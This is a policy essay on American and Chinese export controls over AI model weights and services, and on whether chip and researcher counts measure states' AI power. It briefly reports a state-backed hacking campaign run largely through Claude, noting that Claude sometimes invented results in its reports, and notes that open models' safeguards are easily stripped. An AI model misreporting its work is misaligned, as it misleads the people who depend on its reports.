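Stealing a model is hard, and most states that want someone else's model don't need to. They download published weights, or they pay to use a closed model on a company's servers. The American and Chinese governments can interfere with both, and since January 2025 each has tried to or proposed to. How much a control achieves depends on whether the foreign user already has the weights, is waiting for a company to publish its next model, or relies on a service the company can switch off.

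### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It limited chip exports and required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with the threshold set at 10²⁶ calculations in training. By Epoch AI's estimate, even GPT-5 would have fallen below that threshold.

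Gomes calls the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. It did not cover models whose weights the public could freely download and share. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a rival could already get something better for free. As open models improved, this second exemption would have applied to more closed models. In October 2026 Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored higher than all but one of the closed models on public sale. Had the rule still been in force, it might have covered very few models by then, depending on how officials measured power.

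The department left open models out deliberately, writing that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already warned that rival states could use open models in military planning and intelligence, and could learn from their design. Both would make chip restrictions less effective.

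The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement by August 2026. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei wrote in June 2026 that uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face still counts as publication under American law, so Chinese models can spread worldwide without facing a legal barrier in the United States.

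### The June shutdown

With no general rule in place, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic alone on 12 June 2026, telling the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans. Exemptions followed on 26 June, and access returned on 1 July.

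The directive treated using a model on a company's servers as an export, although the weights never left those servers. It also did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. An allied finance ministry that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access on the same day as everyone else, for reasons unrelated to the ministry.

The letter cut off access immediately, since Anthropic had never published either model and nobody had a copy to fall back on. But it affected more than foreign customers, whereas a company that had already verified its customers' nationality could have cut off only the foreigners. If the big American developers build such checks, a future order could be much narrower, and Washington could more easily keep it in place for longer than 19 days.

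Foreign users also had alternatives. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 to the public since April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. A government running GLM-5.2 on its own machines would have had a weaker model than Fable 5, but the US government could not have cut off its access by letter.

### American limits on Chinese models

In July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports said that some American officials also wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the officials meant this as retaliation for alleged distillation, which the White House had addressed in its April memorandum, NSTM-4.

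The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies and organisations have signed. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses build on advanced models without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want the government to act against unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

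Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, reports that Nvidia organized the letter and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic did not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement, *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. Masnick was unconvinced and argued that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good.

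Amodei worries mainly that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than American ones, and he says that publishing the weights or withholding them makes no difference to that danger. The argument is reasonable for China, which trains its own models. It is much weaker for Russia or Iran, which have no model near the frontier and can only get one if somebody publishes, sells or loses it.

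In October the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, but it did not impose a general ban. China's Ministry of Commerce objected on 20 October that Washington was stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry protested against recent American sanctions on Chinese companies for alleged theft of trade secrets.

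The order may protect American agencies from data leaks, or from hidden defects like those that CrowdStrike looked for in DeepSeek's R1, but it does not restrict other countries' access to Chinese models. It is also hard to apply to Chinese models that Western companies have retrained. A Kimi subscription is plainly a Chinese service, but a civil servant using one of Thomson Reuters' Thomson models would be running a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen.

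### China's draft export catalogue

The best downloadable models come from China, so Beijing's policy matters more than Washington's for a state that depends on them. China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The last revision, in July 2025, added several battery technologies. In *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), CSET took this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

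On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, traces the proposal partly to the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus declared the deal over in August.

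Beijing had also been discussing published weights for months. By early July, Cheung and Wang report, the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to talk about limits on the most advanced models. At a court roundtable in May, the law professor Chen Bing had proposed three tiers. Companies would only have to file a notice for basic open technology, but would need a security assessment and face export controls for frontier technology. They would generally not publish technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

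The draft has a similar structure but is gentler in the middle. Rong reports that it restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

Companies would need a licence to export a model trained on what China calls "important data" and could not export one trained on "core data", whatever its size. Software agents have their own thresholds, such as being able to coordinate 60 agents at once. Companies could not export high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

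| Model | Weights | Published? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Above the size limit, but already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Above the size limit, but already public |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | In the top ten, but already public |

The limit on calculations would probably catch few Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that amount. The limit on weights is easier to reach, but a lab could avoid it by designing a model with just under 2 trillion weights. The ranking would catch such a model, but Rong does not say which ranking counts, and a model in the top ten at release could fall out within weeks.

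### What the draft leaves alone

The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For future releases, the ministry's spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026, *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*) that companies that open-source an AI technology will get automatic licences, so they can generally export as soon as they report. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans the Export of 40 Technologies* (2026) summarises the rules for models above 2 trillion weights in the same way.

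A Chinese company also does not need a licence to sell access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. It does need one to install the model abroad, although the licence can be automatic if the company uses its own cloud there, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). So a foreign ministry could download K3 or pay to query ERNIE 5.0, but Baidu would have to apply for a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on the ministry's own secure network.

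The Chinese draft is close to the reverse of the American letter in June. Washington cut off the service, where the company can see its customers and end their access at any time. The draft leaves the service unrestricted and would require licences when the technology itself changes hands. China's approach makes more sense for selling as widely as possible while keeping control of the technology, and America's makes more sense if the worry is what a customer might do with the model.

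Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, before the catalogue takes effect. The ministry asks for the exporter, recipient, destination, use and price. Those questions suit a contract with one customer much better than a file anybody can download.

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said in *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration, then open-sourced their technology and licensed it abroad. The account was trying to calm fears of a ban. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes the completed registration as a clearance, which is a little stronger than the Chinese wording. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

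Moonshot's release is better evidence. The company launched K3.1 Pro a week after the announcement and had published the weights by 5 November. It had built the model from K3, so it was well above the size limit. Moonshot has not said publicly whether it registered first, but the draft did not stop the largest open release of the autumn.

The comment period closed on 15 November, and there was no public sign of a final catalogue in the following weeks. For the last revision, the ministry asked for comments on 2 January 2025 and adopted the changes that July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect in about April or May 2027. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies now care most about whether clearer practical guidance will follow.

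In October CNAS introduced *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by saying that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's attitude. That seems right, even though the draft has blocked nothing so far. Until October, a Chinese lab could publish its best weights without an export licence. Under the draft it would need one, and approval would be automatic only as long as officials wanted. If they changed their minds, the registration system, thresholds and legal powers would already be in place.

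### The measures against three situations

| Measure | Weights already downloaded | Next generation | Access as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, withdrawn in 2025 | No effect | Licence to send the strongest closed weights abroad, none to publish | Not covered |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | No effect, since neither model was downloadable | Would need a new letter | Cut off, then restored |
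| US order on civilian agencies | Binds only the agencies | Binds only the agencies | Binds only the agencies |
| China's draft catalogue | Excluded | Licence needed, automatic for open-source releases | Excluded |

None of these measures takes anything away from a foreign state that already has the weights, and almost no measure short of seizing its computers would.

For the next generation of models, the American controls that matter most are on chips. A day after the Commerce Department's November rule on renting chips abroad took effect, Huxiu's *China's Great AI Migration* (2026) relayed a report that Moonshot had given up a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300s in Indonesia. The controls could either hinder or encourage open releases. Moonshot might train its next model more slowly, but a worse chip shortage would also give it more reason to publish the weights.

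### The case for controls

The strongest argument for control is that nobody can take back a dangerous model that a company publishes by mistake, whereas a government can lift a mistaken block, as Washington did in June. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards. A safe open model would therefore have to lack the dangerous ability itself, which is hard to achieve. When Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, the model lost less than ten points on the company's own hacking test.

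Controls can also give defenders time. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, withholding a closed model with a new hacking ability gives software companies roughly that long to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. This goal is much more modest than keeping the ability from rivals permanently, but a control can achieve it.

### The case against

Critics usually reply that controls by one country send customers to another. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. Writers in Lawfare, an American journal of security law, reject the assumption that the United States can capture most of AI's economic gains by keeping its best models from rivals. The evidence on substitutes mostly supports the critics. National programmes rarely built on Chinese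 weights before 2025, but several now do.

The argument about defence is harder to settle. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on unpatched versions of Firefox are alarming, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox and signed the July letter, can run the same model on its own code before anyone else does. An open model helps the side that acts first, which will often be the attacker when software is slow to update, as in hospital equipment.

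American law may also limit what Washington can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that courts might or might not treat weights as speech, and that any licensing system should include the protections that speech gets. Beijing does not face this constraint, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop them from publishing weights, by legal or other means.

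The two sides' positions match their commercial interests fairly closely. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sell the chips or the hosting that open models run on, while Anthropic sells only closed models. This does not make any of their arguments wrong, but their disagreement is weak evidence of where the balance of risks lies.

Some proposals fall between a ban and complete freedom. Özcan and colleagues would use a risk assessment to decide how openly a developer may release a model, which is quite similar to what Chen Bing proposed for China. Tech Policy Press opposes bans but would make developers of both open and closed models reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open models of its own, so that China does not become the only serious supplier. One country would have difficulty enforcing any of these alone, since a developer elsewhere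 could publish a model that the country's rules restricted.

### Planning on the next release

A state can reasonably expect Chinese companies to keep publishing strong models for the next several months, because their reasons for doing so have not changed. Webster writes that publishing brings worldwide attention and attracts investors and talent, that cheap open models put pressure on American companies, and that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve customers directly. An executive at Zhipu has said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so publishing was the only way into that market. In July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness."

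In the same speech Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the most capable models need expensive hardware and the state already watches China's internet closely. He thinks officials are more likely to act over cyber threats to China's own interests. The draft catalogue is consistent with this, since it would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would count as either. If officials decided it fell under the ban, automatic licences would not help.

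A state planning two or more years ahead therefore depends on a political decision in Beijing. Chinese companies could also stop releasing weights for their own reasons, and ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed. American and French developers publish weights too, but according to Hedlin most capable open models are Chinese, so a state that lost the Chinese supply would have to settle for weaker ones.

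On Epoch AI's general index, the frontier rose 8 points in the eight months to April 2026 and 16 points in the next six and a half. At those rates, if no new open models appeared, the best ones already downloaded would fall roughly 12 to 30 points further behind over a year, beyond the 8 points by which open models usually trail.

Beijing could also favour some buyers over others. It promises extra support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Another article in Lawfare compares open weights with the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain a strong position in a network it could no longer do without. A downloaded model, unlike a telecoms network, goes on working without its supplier's parts and repairs,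 but users of both depend on the supplier for upgrades.

How much a government loses without new model releases depends on what it uses the models for. A government that uses a downloaded model to translate documents or search its archives could keep the same one for years and lose little. One that uses it to find security holes in its own networks needs a model about as good as the attackers', so going without new releases would weaken its defenses within months.

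## Compute and talent as measures of the balance

Analysts who compare states in AI usually count accelerators, and some also count researchers. One can test this method by comparing the capability these counts would have suggested for each user with the capability that user ended up with.

| User | What its own chips and researchers suggest | What it had in practice | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
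| Moonshot | A model well behind the American ones | K3, third on a general index | Too few chips to serve its customers |
| The PLA | Wide use of AI | Many tenders, little confirmed use | Data, trust, isolated networks |
| T-Bank | A modest Russian model | Olympiad mathematics scores four times those of Russian rivals | Waits for Alibaba's next release |
| Hackers behind LAMEHUG | Very little | Qwen, on an American host | The host could cut them off |
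| Sber | A model behind the frontier | A model behind the frontier | Computing power |
| Allied users of Claude Fable 5 | Varies by country | Nothing for 19 days | An American order |

Counting chips measures capability most accurately for Sber, which trained its own model. It underestimates T-Bank and the hackers, who used other people's weights, and overestimates the PLA. An analyst counting chips would also have missed the June shutdown, when allied ministries lost access to Fable 5 regardless of how many accelerators they owned.

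The documented cases give no reason to doubt that accelerator counts indicate the scale at which a state can run AI. None shows a state with few accelerators running a hundred thousand agents. But nearly all the documented uses are small, partly because a hacking campaign or a procurement tender is easier to discover than a model on a closed network.

### The case for counting chips

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year and argued that this would matter less than people thought. Training a top model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, so a country with fewer chips can still build one, just as a company with few production lines can still make one excellent product. But such a company cannot make many products at once, experiment widely or supply a large market.

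Heim also compares AI systems to remote employees. A country's chips limit how many it can employ, so a country with ten times the computing power can put ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. The gains feed economic growth, and the advantage compounds. The American lead in his own chart is smaller than ten to one. The United States has 77 percent of total capacity and China has 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one. That is still a large lead, and it is about seven to one in newer figures for chips added since 2022.

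More efficient methods do not remove the lead of a state with more computing power. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) accepts that efficiency gains make AI available to more people, but argues that computing power determines how far anyone can scale those gains. If a new method lets each accelerator run four agents instead of two, a state with 50,000 accelerators goes from 100,000 agents to 200,000, and a state with a million goes from 2 million to 4 million. The ratio stays at 20 to 1, but the gap doubles from 1.9 million agents to 3.8 million.

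The boldest version of the argument is that if agents do AI research, a country's inference chips determine how many researchers it has. The lab with the most agents would then find better methods sooner, build better agents and pull further ahead. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* uses this reasoning to call for tighter controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to inference. It adds that China's computing power is scattered over many sites, which hinders training more than inference.

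How strongly a lead compounds depends on how quickly extra agents stop being useful. A simple way to write this is

research speed ∝ (computing power)^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. A lab with 20 times the computing power would work 20 times as fast if λ were 1, about 4.5 times as fast if it were 0.5, and less than twice as fast if it were 0.2. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for research done mostly by AI. *AI 2027* in effect assumes a fairly high value, which is why the lab that steals Agent-2 in the scenario falls behind again with half its rival's chips.

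Even if λ is high, a national total overstates what a government can use. Most American chips belong to companies that have promised them to customers. Some tasks that matter to a state also take very little computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. Any government could have afforded to try, although no public model completed the attack at the time.

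### What published weights change

American rules keep the newest chips out of China but let anyone download Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that Chinese developers can therefore build on models that American labs trained with chips that are hard to buy in China. Russian developers now build on Chinese models in the same way.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that chip controls can delay a rival but can no longer determine who leads. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen. The article concedes that downloads are not the same as products or revenue. They also do not measure fielded capability, since one test server can download the same file many times.

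A weights file is only one part of what a state needs to field AI. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI", DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) treats this as a sign of how much a state needs besides the weights. Malaysia could download DeepSeek without asking anyone, but it needed chips to run it, and its choice of Huawei chips gave Washington something to object to.

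Adopters also depend on the next release. Sharma thinks this dependence is shallow for now, because a ministry can move to an American model in a few months. It would deepen if fine-tuned models, software tools and trained engineers accumulated around Chinese models faster than users could switch. Chinese companies seem to be working towards that, though moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out in spring 2026.

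Published weights have mostly raised the minimum level of AI available to states. A state with few chips may now have capable AI, but a state that wants to run many AI tasks at once still needs about as many chips as before.

### When models trained with little compute catch up

The two arguments partly disagree about what to measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make that disagreement precise. They compare a frontier developer, which spends exponentially more on training each year, with one that spends a constant amount. Chips and methods improve for both, so even the constant spender's "effective compute" grows:

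constant spender = C₀ × (g_a × g_h)^t

frontier developer = C₀ × (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t

C₀ is the compute both start with, and t is the number of years. Each year, methods improve by a factor of g_a and chips by a factor of g_h, and the frontier developer raises its spending by a factor of g_i. The gap in compute grows forever, but whether the gap in performance does too depends on the measure of performance.

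If the measure has a ceiling, the gap between leader and follower eventually closes. On a test marked out of 100, the leader can gain little once it nears full marks, so the follower later reaches almost the same score. The paper calls such measures "meek", after the line that the meek shall inherit the earth, and calls measures on which the gap lasts "mighty".

A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. The proof assumes a reasonably smooth curve. If the follower's compute triples every year and the leader's grows twelvefold, the logarithms of both grow in a straight line, the leader's about 2.3 times as steeply. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference of about 0.8. Any measure that grows at least as fast as log(log C) therefore leaves a permanent gap, and many useful quantities grow much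 faster.

The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and the model fails each step with probability ε. The longest task that it finishes with probability q has

n = log(q) ÷ log(1 − ε)

steps. Take a follower that fails one step in 100 and a leader that fails one in 200. On a test of single steps they score 99 and 99.5 percent, which looks like a tie. But for tasks they finish half the time, the follower manages 69 steps and the leader 138. If they later improve to one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000, their scores are 99.99 and 99.999 percent, while the lengths are about 6,900 and 69,000 steps. The gap in scores has almost disappeared and the gap in length has grown from twofold to tenfold.

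By the paper's calculation from standard scaling laws, leaders in AI need roughly 90 times as much training compute to halve their models' error rate.

The value of extra compute depends on its purpose. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer helps only against another chess program. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar distinction for dangerous abilities. Helping someone reproduce a known software flaw requires a fixed level of ability, which models trained with little compute will eventually reach. The number of targets an attacker can hit, or the ability to adapt to an active defender, may have no such limit. Chip controls can only delay a rival in gaining the first kind of ability, but they could preserve a lead in the second.

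The results describe the long run, and on a measure with a ceiling the gap usually widens before it narrows. The paper also assumes that better methods spread to everyone, so followers would progress more slowly if companies kept their methods secret. A state with one downloaded model and no prospect of another is worse off than the paper's constant spender, because its weights never improve and its score on a test with a ceiling stays the same while the leader's rises to the maximum.

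Fogelson and colleagues do not address the case where the number of chips matters most, when one side uses its extra chips to do more tasks instead of doing one task better.

### Two states with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. State A has the newest model and 1,000,000 accelerators. State B has weights five months old and 50,000 accelerators. The work each can do on a task is

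work = q × min(N, D)

where N is the number of accelerators the state has, D is the number the task can make use of, and q is 1 if the state's model can do the task and 0 if it cannot. To keep things simple, both models run at the same speed.

| Task | State A | State B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and index a foreign ministry's incoming documents, which needs 5,000 accelerators | 5,000 | 5,000 | Equal |
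| Run as many software agents as possible, which absorbs every accelerator | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 20 to 1 |
| Break into a network that only the newest model can break into | 5,000 | 0 | No ratio, since B cannot do it at all |

The two states are the same in every row. On tasks that both models can do, the states are equal as long as the task can use no more than 50,000 accelerators. Above that, the ratio between them rises gradually, to 4 to 1 for a task that can use 200,000 and 20 to 1 for one that can use a million.

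The equal result is for a single job. B can do ten jobs the size of the translation task at once, and A can do 200. If B's government has fifteen such jobs, five have to wait, so a state that uses AI for many purposes will run short of chips even if each purpose needs only a few.

The 20 to 1 result assumes that A can use all its chips. If companies in A have committed 95 percent of them to customers, A has 50,000 to spare and the two states are level until A's government takes over the rest.

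In practice, a weaker model seldom fails every time at something a stronger one can do. In the British and American test, K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models completed it six or seven times. If attempts are independent and failure costs nothing, ten attempts with a 10 percent chance each give

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

which is about as good as one attempt by a leading model. B could then make up for an older model by spending more computing power. One success in ten is a shaky estimate, though, and against a real network each failure might alert the defenders. If the older model's chance is truly zero, no number of attempts will help.

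A's advantage at breaking into the network is also temporary. If developers keep publishing weights at the same pace, about five months later B will be able to download a model that can break in too. A may have finished by then, or moved on to something B still cannot do.

### Why stolen plans did not produce a stealth fighter

The example assumes that B can use the weights as soon as it has them, but research on weapons gives some reason to doubt that. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that rising powers now gain much less from copying the leaders' weapons than they once did, even when they have stolen the plans. Scholars had long expected such states to catch up cheaply by copying, which the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness.

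The reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each additional part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. A copier therefore needs two things that plans do not provide:

- **Absorptive capacity**, meaning the laboratories, machines and skilled workers needed to make use of someone else's design. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.
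- **Tacit knowledge**, which people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. Americans themselves lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material in their own nuclear warheads. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two cases. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany, which had little experience of building warships, copied it within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, with far more money and access to foreign technology than Germany had, and about twenty years later its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that China had spent over $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. The study stops in 2018, and two scholars responded to it in an exchange in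 the same journal (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019, *Correspondence*).

Most of this does not apply to running a model that has already been trained. Developers need a great deal of tacit knowledge to train a good model, but users need none of it, because the result is already in the weights. Absorptive capacity is also much easier to get, since the accelerators are standard products and the software to run an open-weight model is public. Among the weapons Gilli and Gilli consider, the nearest equivalent would be a working F-22 that anyone could copy for free, although each copy of a model still needs computing power to run, as each aircraft would need fuel.

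The argument does apply to making the next model and to building a model into a weapon or a command system. Andrea Gilli told Gady that an American component could cause unexpected problems in a Chinese aircraft because it was designed for a different aircraft. A general-purpose language model likewise was not designed for an army's command system, and PLA researchers complain of unstable tactical advice and poor results on weak networks.

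Model weights might also make other technology easier to copy. Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that computers, including AI, could support engineers' intuition but not replace it. A state that downloads a strong coding model has engineering help that the Soviet Union never had. In *AI 2027*, the thieves who take Agent-2 use it to get their mismatched accelerators to work together. The more engineering AI can do, the less a state needs its own experienced people, which also weakens Gilli and Gilli's argument about physical weapons.

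### The ability to adopt

The political scientist Michael Horowitz took another view in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Under his adoption capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Every European power had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate troops quickly. The British invented the aircraft carrier but at first used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships, because battleship officers ran the navy. The Americans and Japanese used carriers as floating airfields.

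*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applied the theory to AI before large language models existed. Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it grew out of commercial technology, since a trained algorithm is software. If most countries could not afford the training, he thought it would spread more slowly, through trade, agreements or spying. Open-weight models combine elements of both cases, because companies train them at great expense and then publish them for free. He also wrote that running a finished algorithm takes far less computing power than training it, which is true for a single question but not for 100,000 agents running all day.

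Horowitz distinguishes uses of AI that fit into an existing organisation from those that disrupt it. Software that sorts drone footage threatens nobody's career, so the Pentagon adopted it fairly easily. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, threatened the status of pilots, and the US military did not fund it. Chinese units mostly ask for translation, document writing and analysis, which fits this pattern.

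A rough calculation shows how slow adoption can outweigh a better model:

age of the model in use = lag when the project starts + months to field it

Suppose one army starts with the newest model and takes 24 months to put it into service, while another starts with a model five months behind and takes 12. In this invented example, the first army's model is 24 months old when it enters service and the second's is 17, so the army that started behind fields the newer model.

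Skill in using AI also matters in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The tools were largely open source and unsophisticated, but the way the group organised the work and the share the AI did were new. The group broke into a few of its targets, and its members had to check Claude's reports because it sometimes invented results.

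Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University takes a similar view of whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology across all their industries, not by dominating the newest sector. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools across the economy. Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI skills in the same way.

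Both theories have a drawback for judging the balance in advance. Horowitz acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. Ding's evidence comes from changes that took decades, while a spy agency can start using a downloaded model within weeks. Adoption probably explains more about armies and economies than about small expert units, which have less to reorganise.

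### Researchers

Only people who know how to train models can make the next one, at least until AI can do most of that work. Just Security's article takes this point furthest. It would judge American leadership partly by whether top engineers still choose to start companies in the United States, and it points out that chip controls don't produce breakthroughs or attract talent.

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's results support this view, because both companies came close to the frontier with a fraction of their rivals' chips. Gilli and Gilli's work also supports it. Andrea Gilli told Gady that experience in designing complex systems is lost quickly unless people keep using it. A country that relies on downloaded models and lets its training teams break up could lose the ability to train its own. Sber's training programme protects Russia against that.

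Researchers cannot do much without chips. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of frontier AI rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems. Sber has people who can design an original architecture, but its best model is about level with a Chinese one from late 2025. More researchers would probably not bring Sber to the frontier without many more accelerators.

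Publishing weights also lets countries benefit from researchers who work elsewhere. A count of Russian researchers does not reflect Russia's access to K3.1 Pro, because the people who made it work in Beijing. The number of researchers a country has is a fair guide to whether it could make a new model if others stopped publishing, but a poor guide to what it can use today. It will become less useful for both purposes if AI takes over more of the research, because research will then depend on how many agents a country can run.

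### What happens to stability

Latent power, such as industrial capacity, used to give rivals some warning, because a state needed years to turn its steel industry into tanks and other states could watch the factories. A government can repurpose AI accelerators much faster. It can take over a commercial data centre, download a model and start running it within weeks, so a rival might have little time to respond. That timeline is realistic for hacking or sorting intelligence, but the PLA usually allows suppliers three to six months to deliver an AI system, and changing how an army fights takes much longer.

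Chip counts can understate or overstate a state's strength. In the two-state example, a ratio of 20 to 1 would make B look harmless, although B could match A on any job that needs 5,000 accelerators. The same ratio would overstate A's strength if A's chips were busy serving customers. The counts can also be badly wrong. Heim reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export controls. Those dies gave China computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100s, when even the highest smuggling estimates were in the tens of thousands of chips.

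Rivals also cannot see who has a copy of a model's weights. For published weights this is a small problem, because a cautious government can assume that everybody has them. Stolen weights are more dangerous because A might attack or threaten B believing that only A has a certain hacking ability, when B has had a copy of A's model for months. A country that had stolen nothing could not prove it either, because inspectors cannot confirm the absence of a two-terabyte file the way they can count missiles.

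*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the protection of weights an important role. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts. The first is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI expects rivals to sabotage its project through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. The second is nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third is competitiveness, in which states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

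Hendrycks and colleagues base their nonproliferation proposals for AI on the controls on weapons of mass destruction. They would treat high-end chips much as governments treat fissile material, tracking them and stopping smuggling. A separate measure, information security, would keep the weights of the most advanced models out of the hands of rogue actors.

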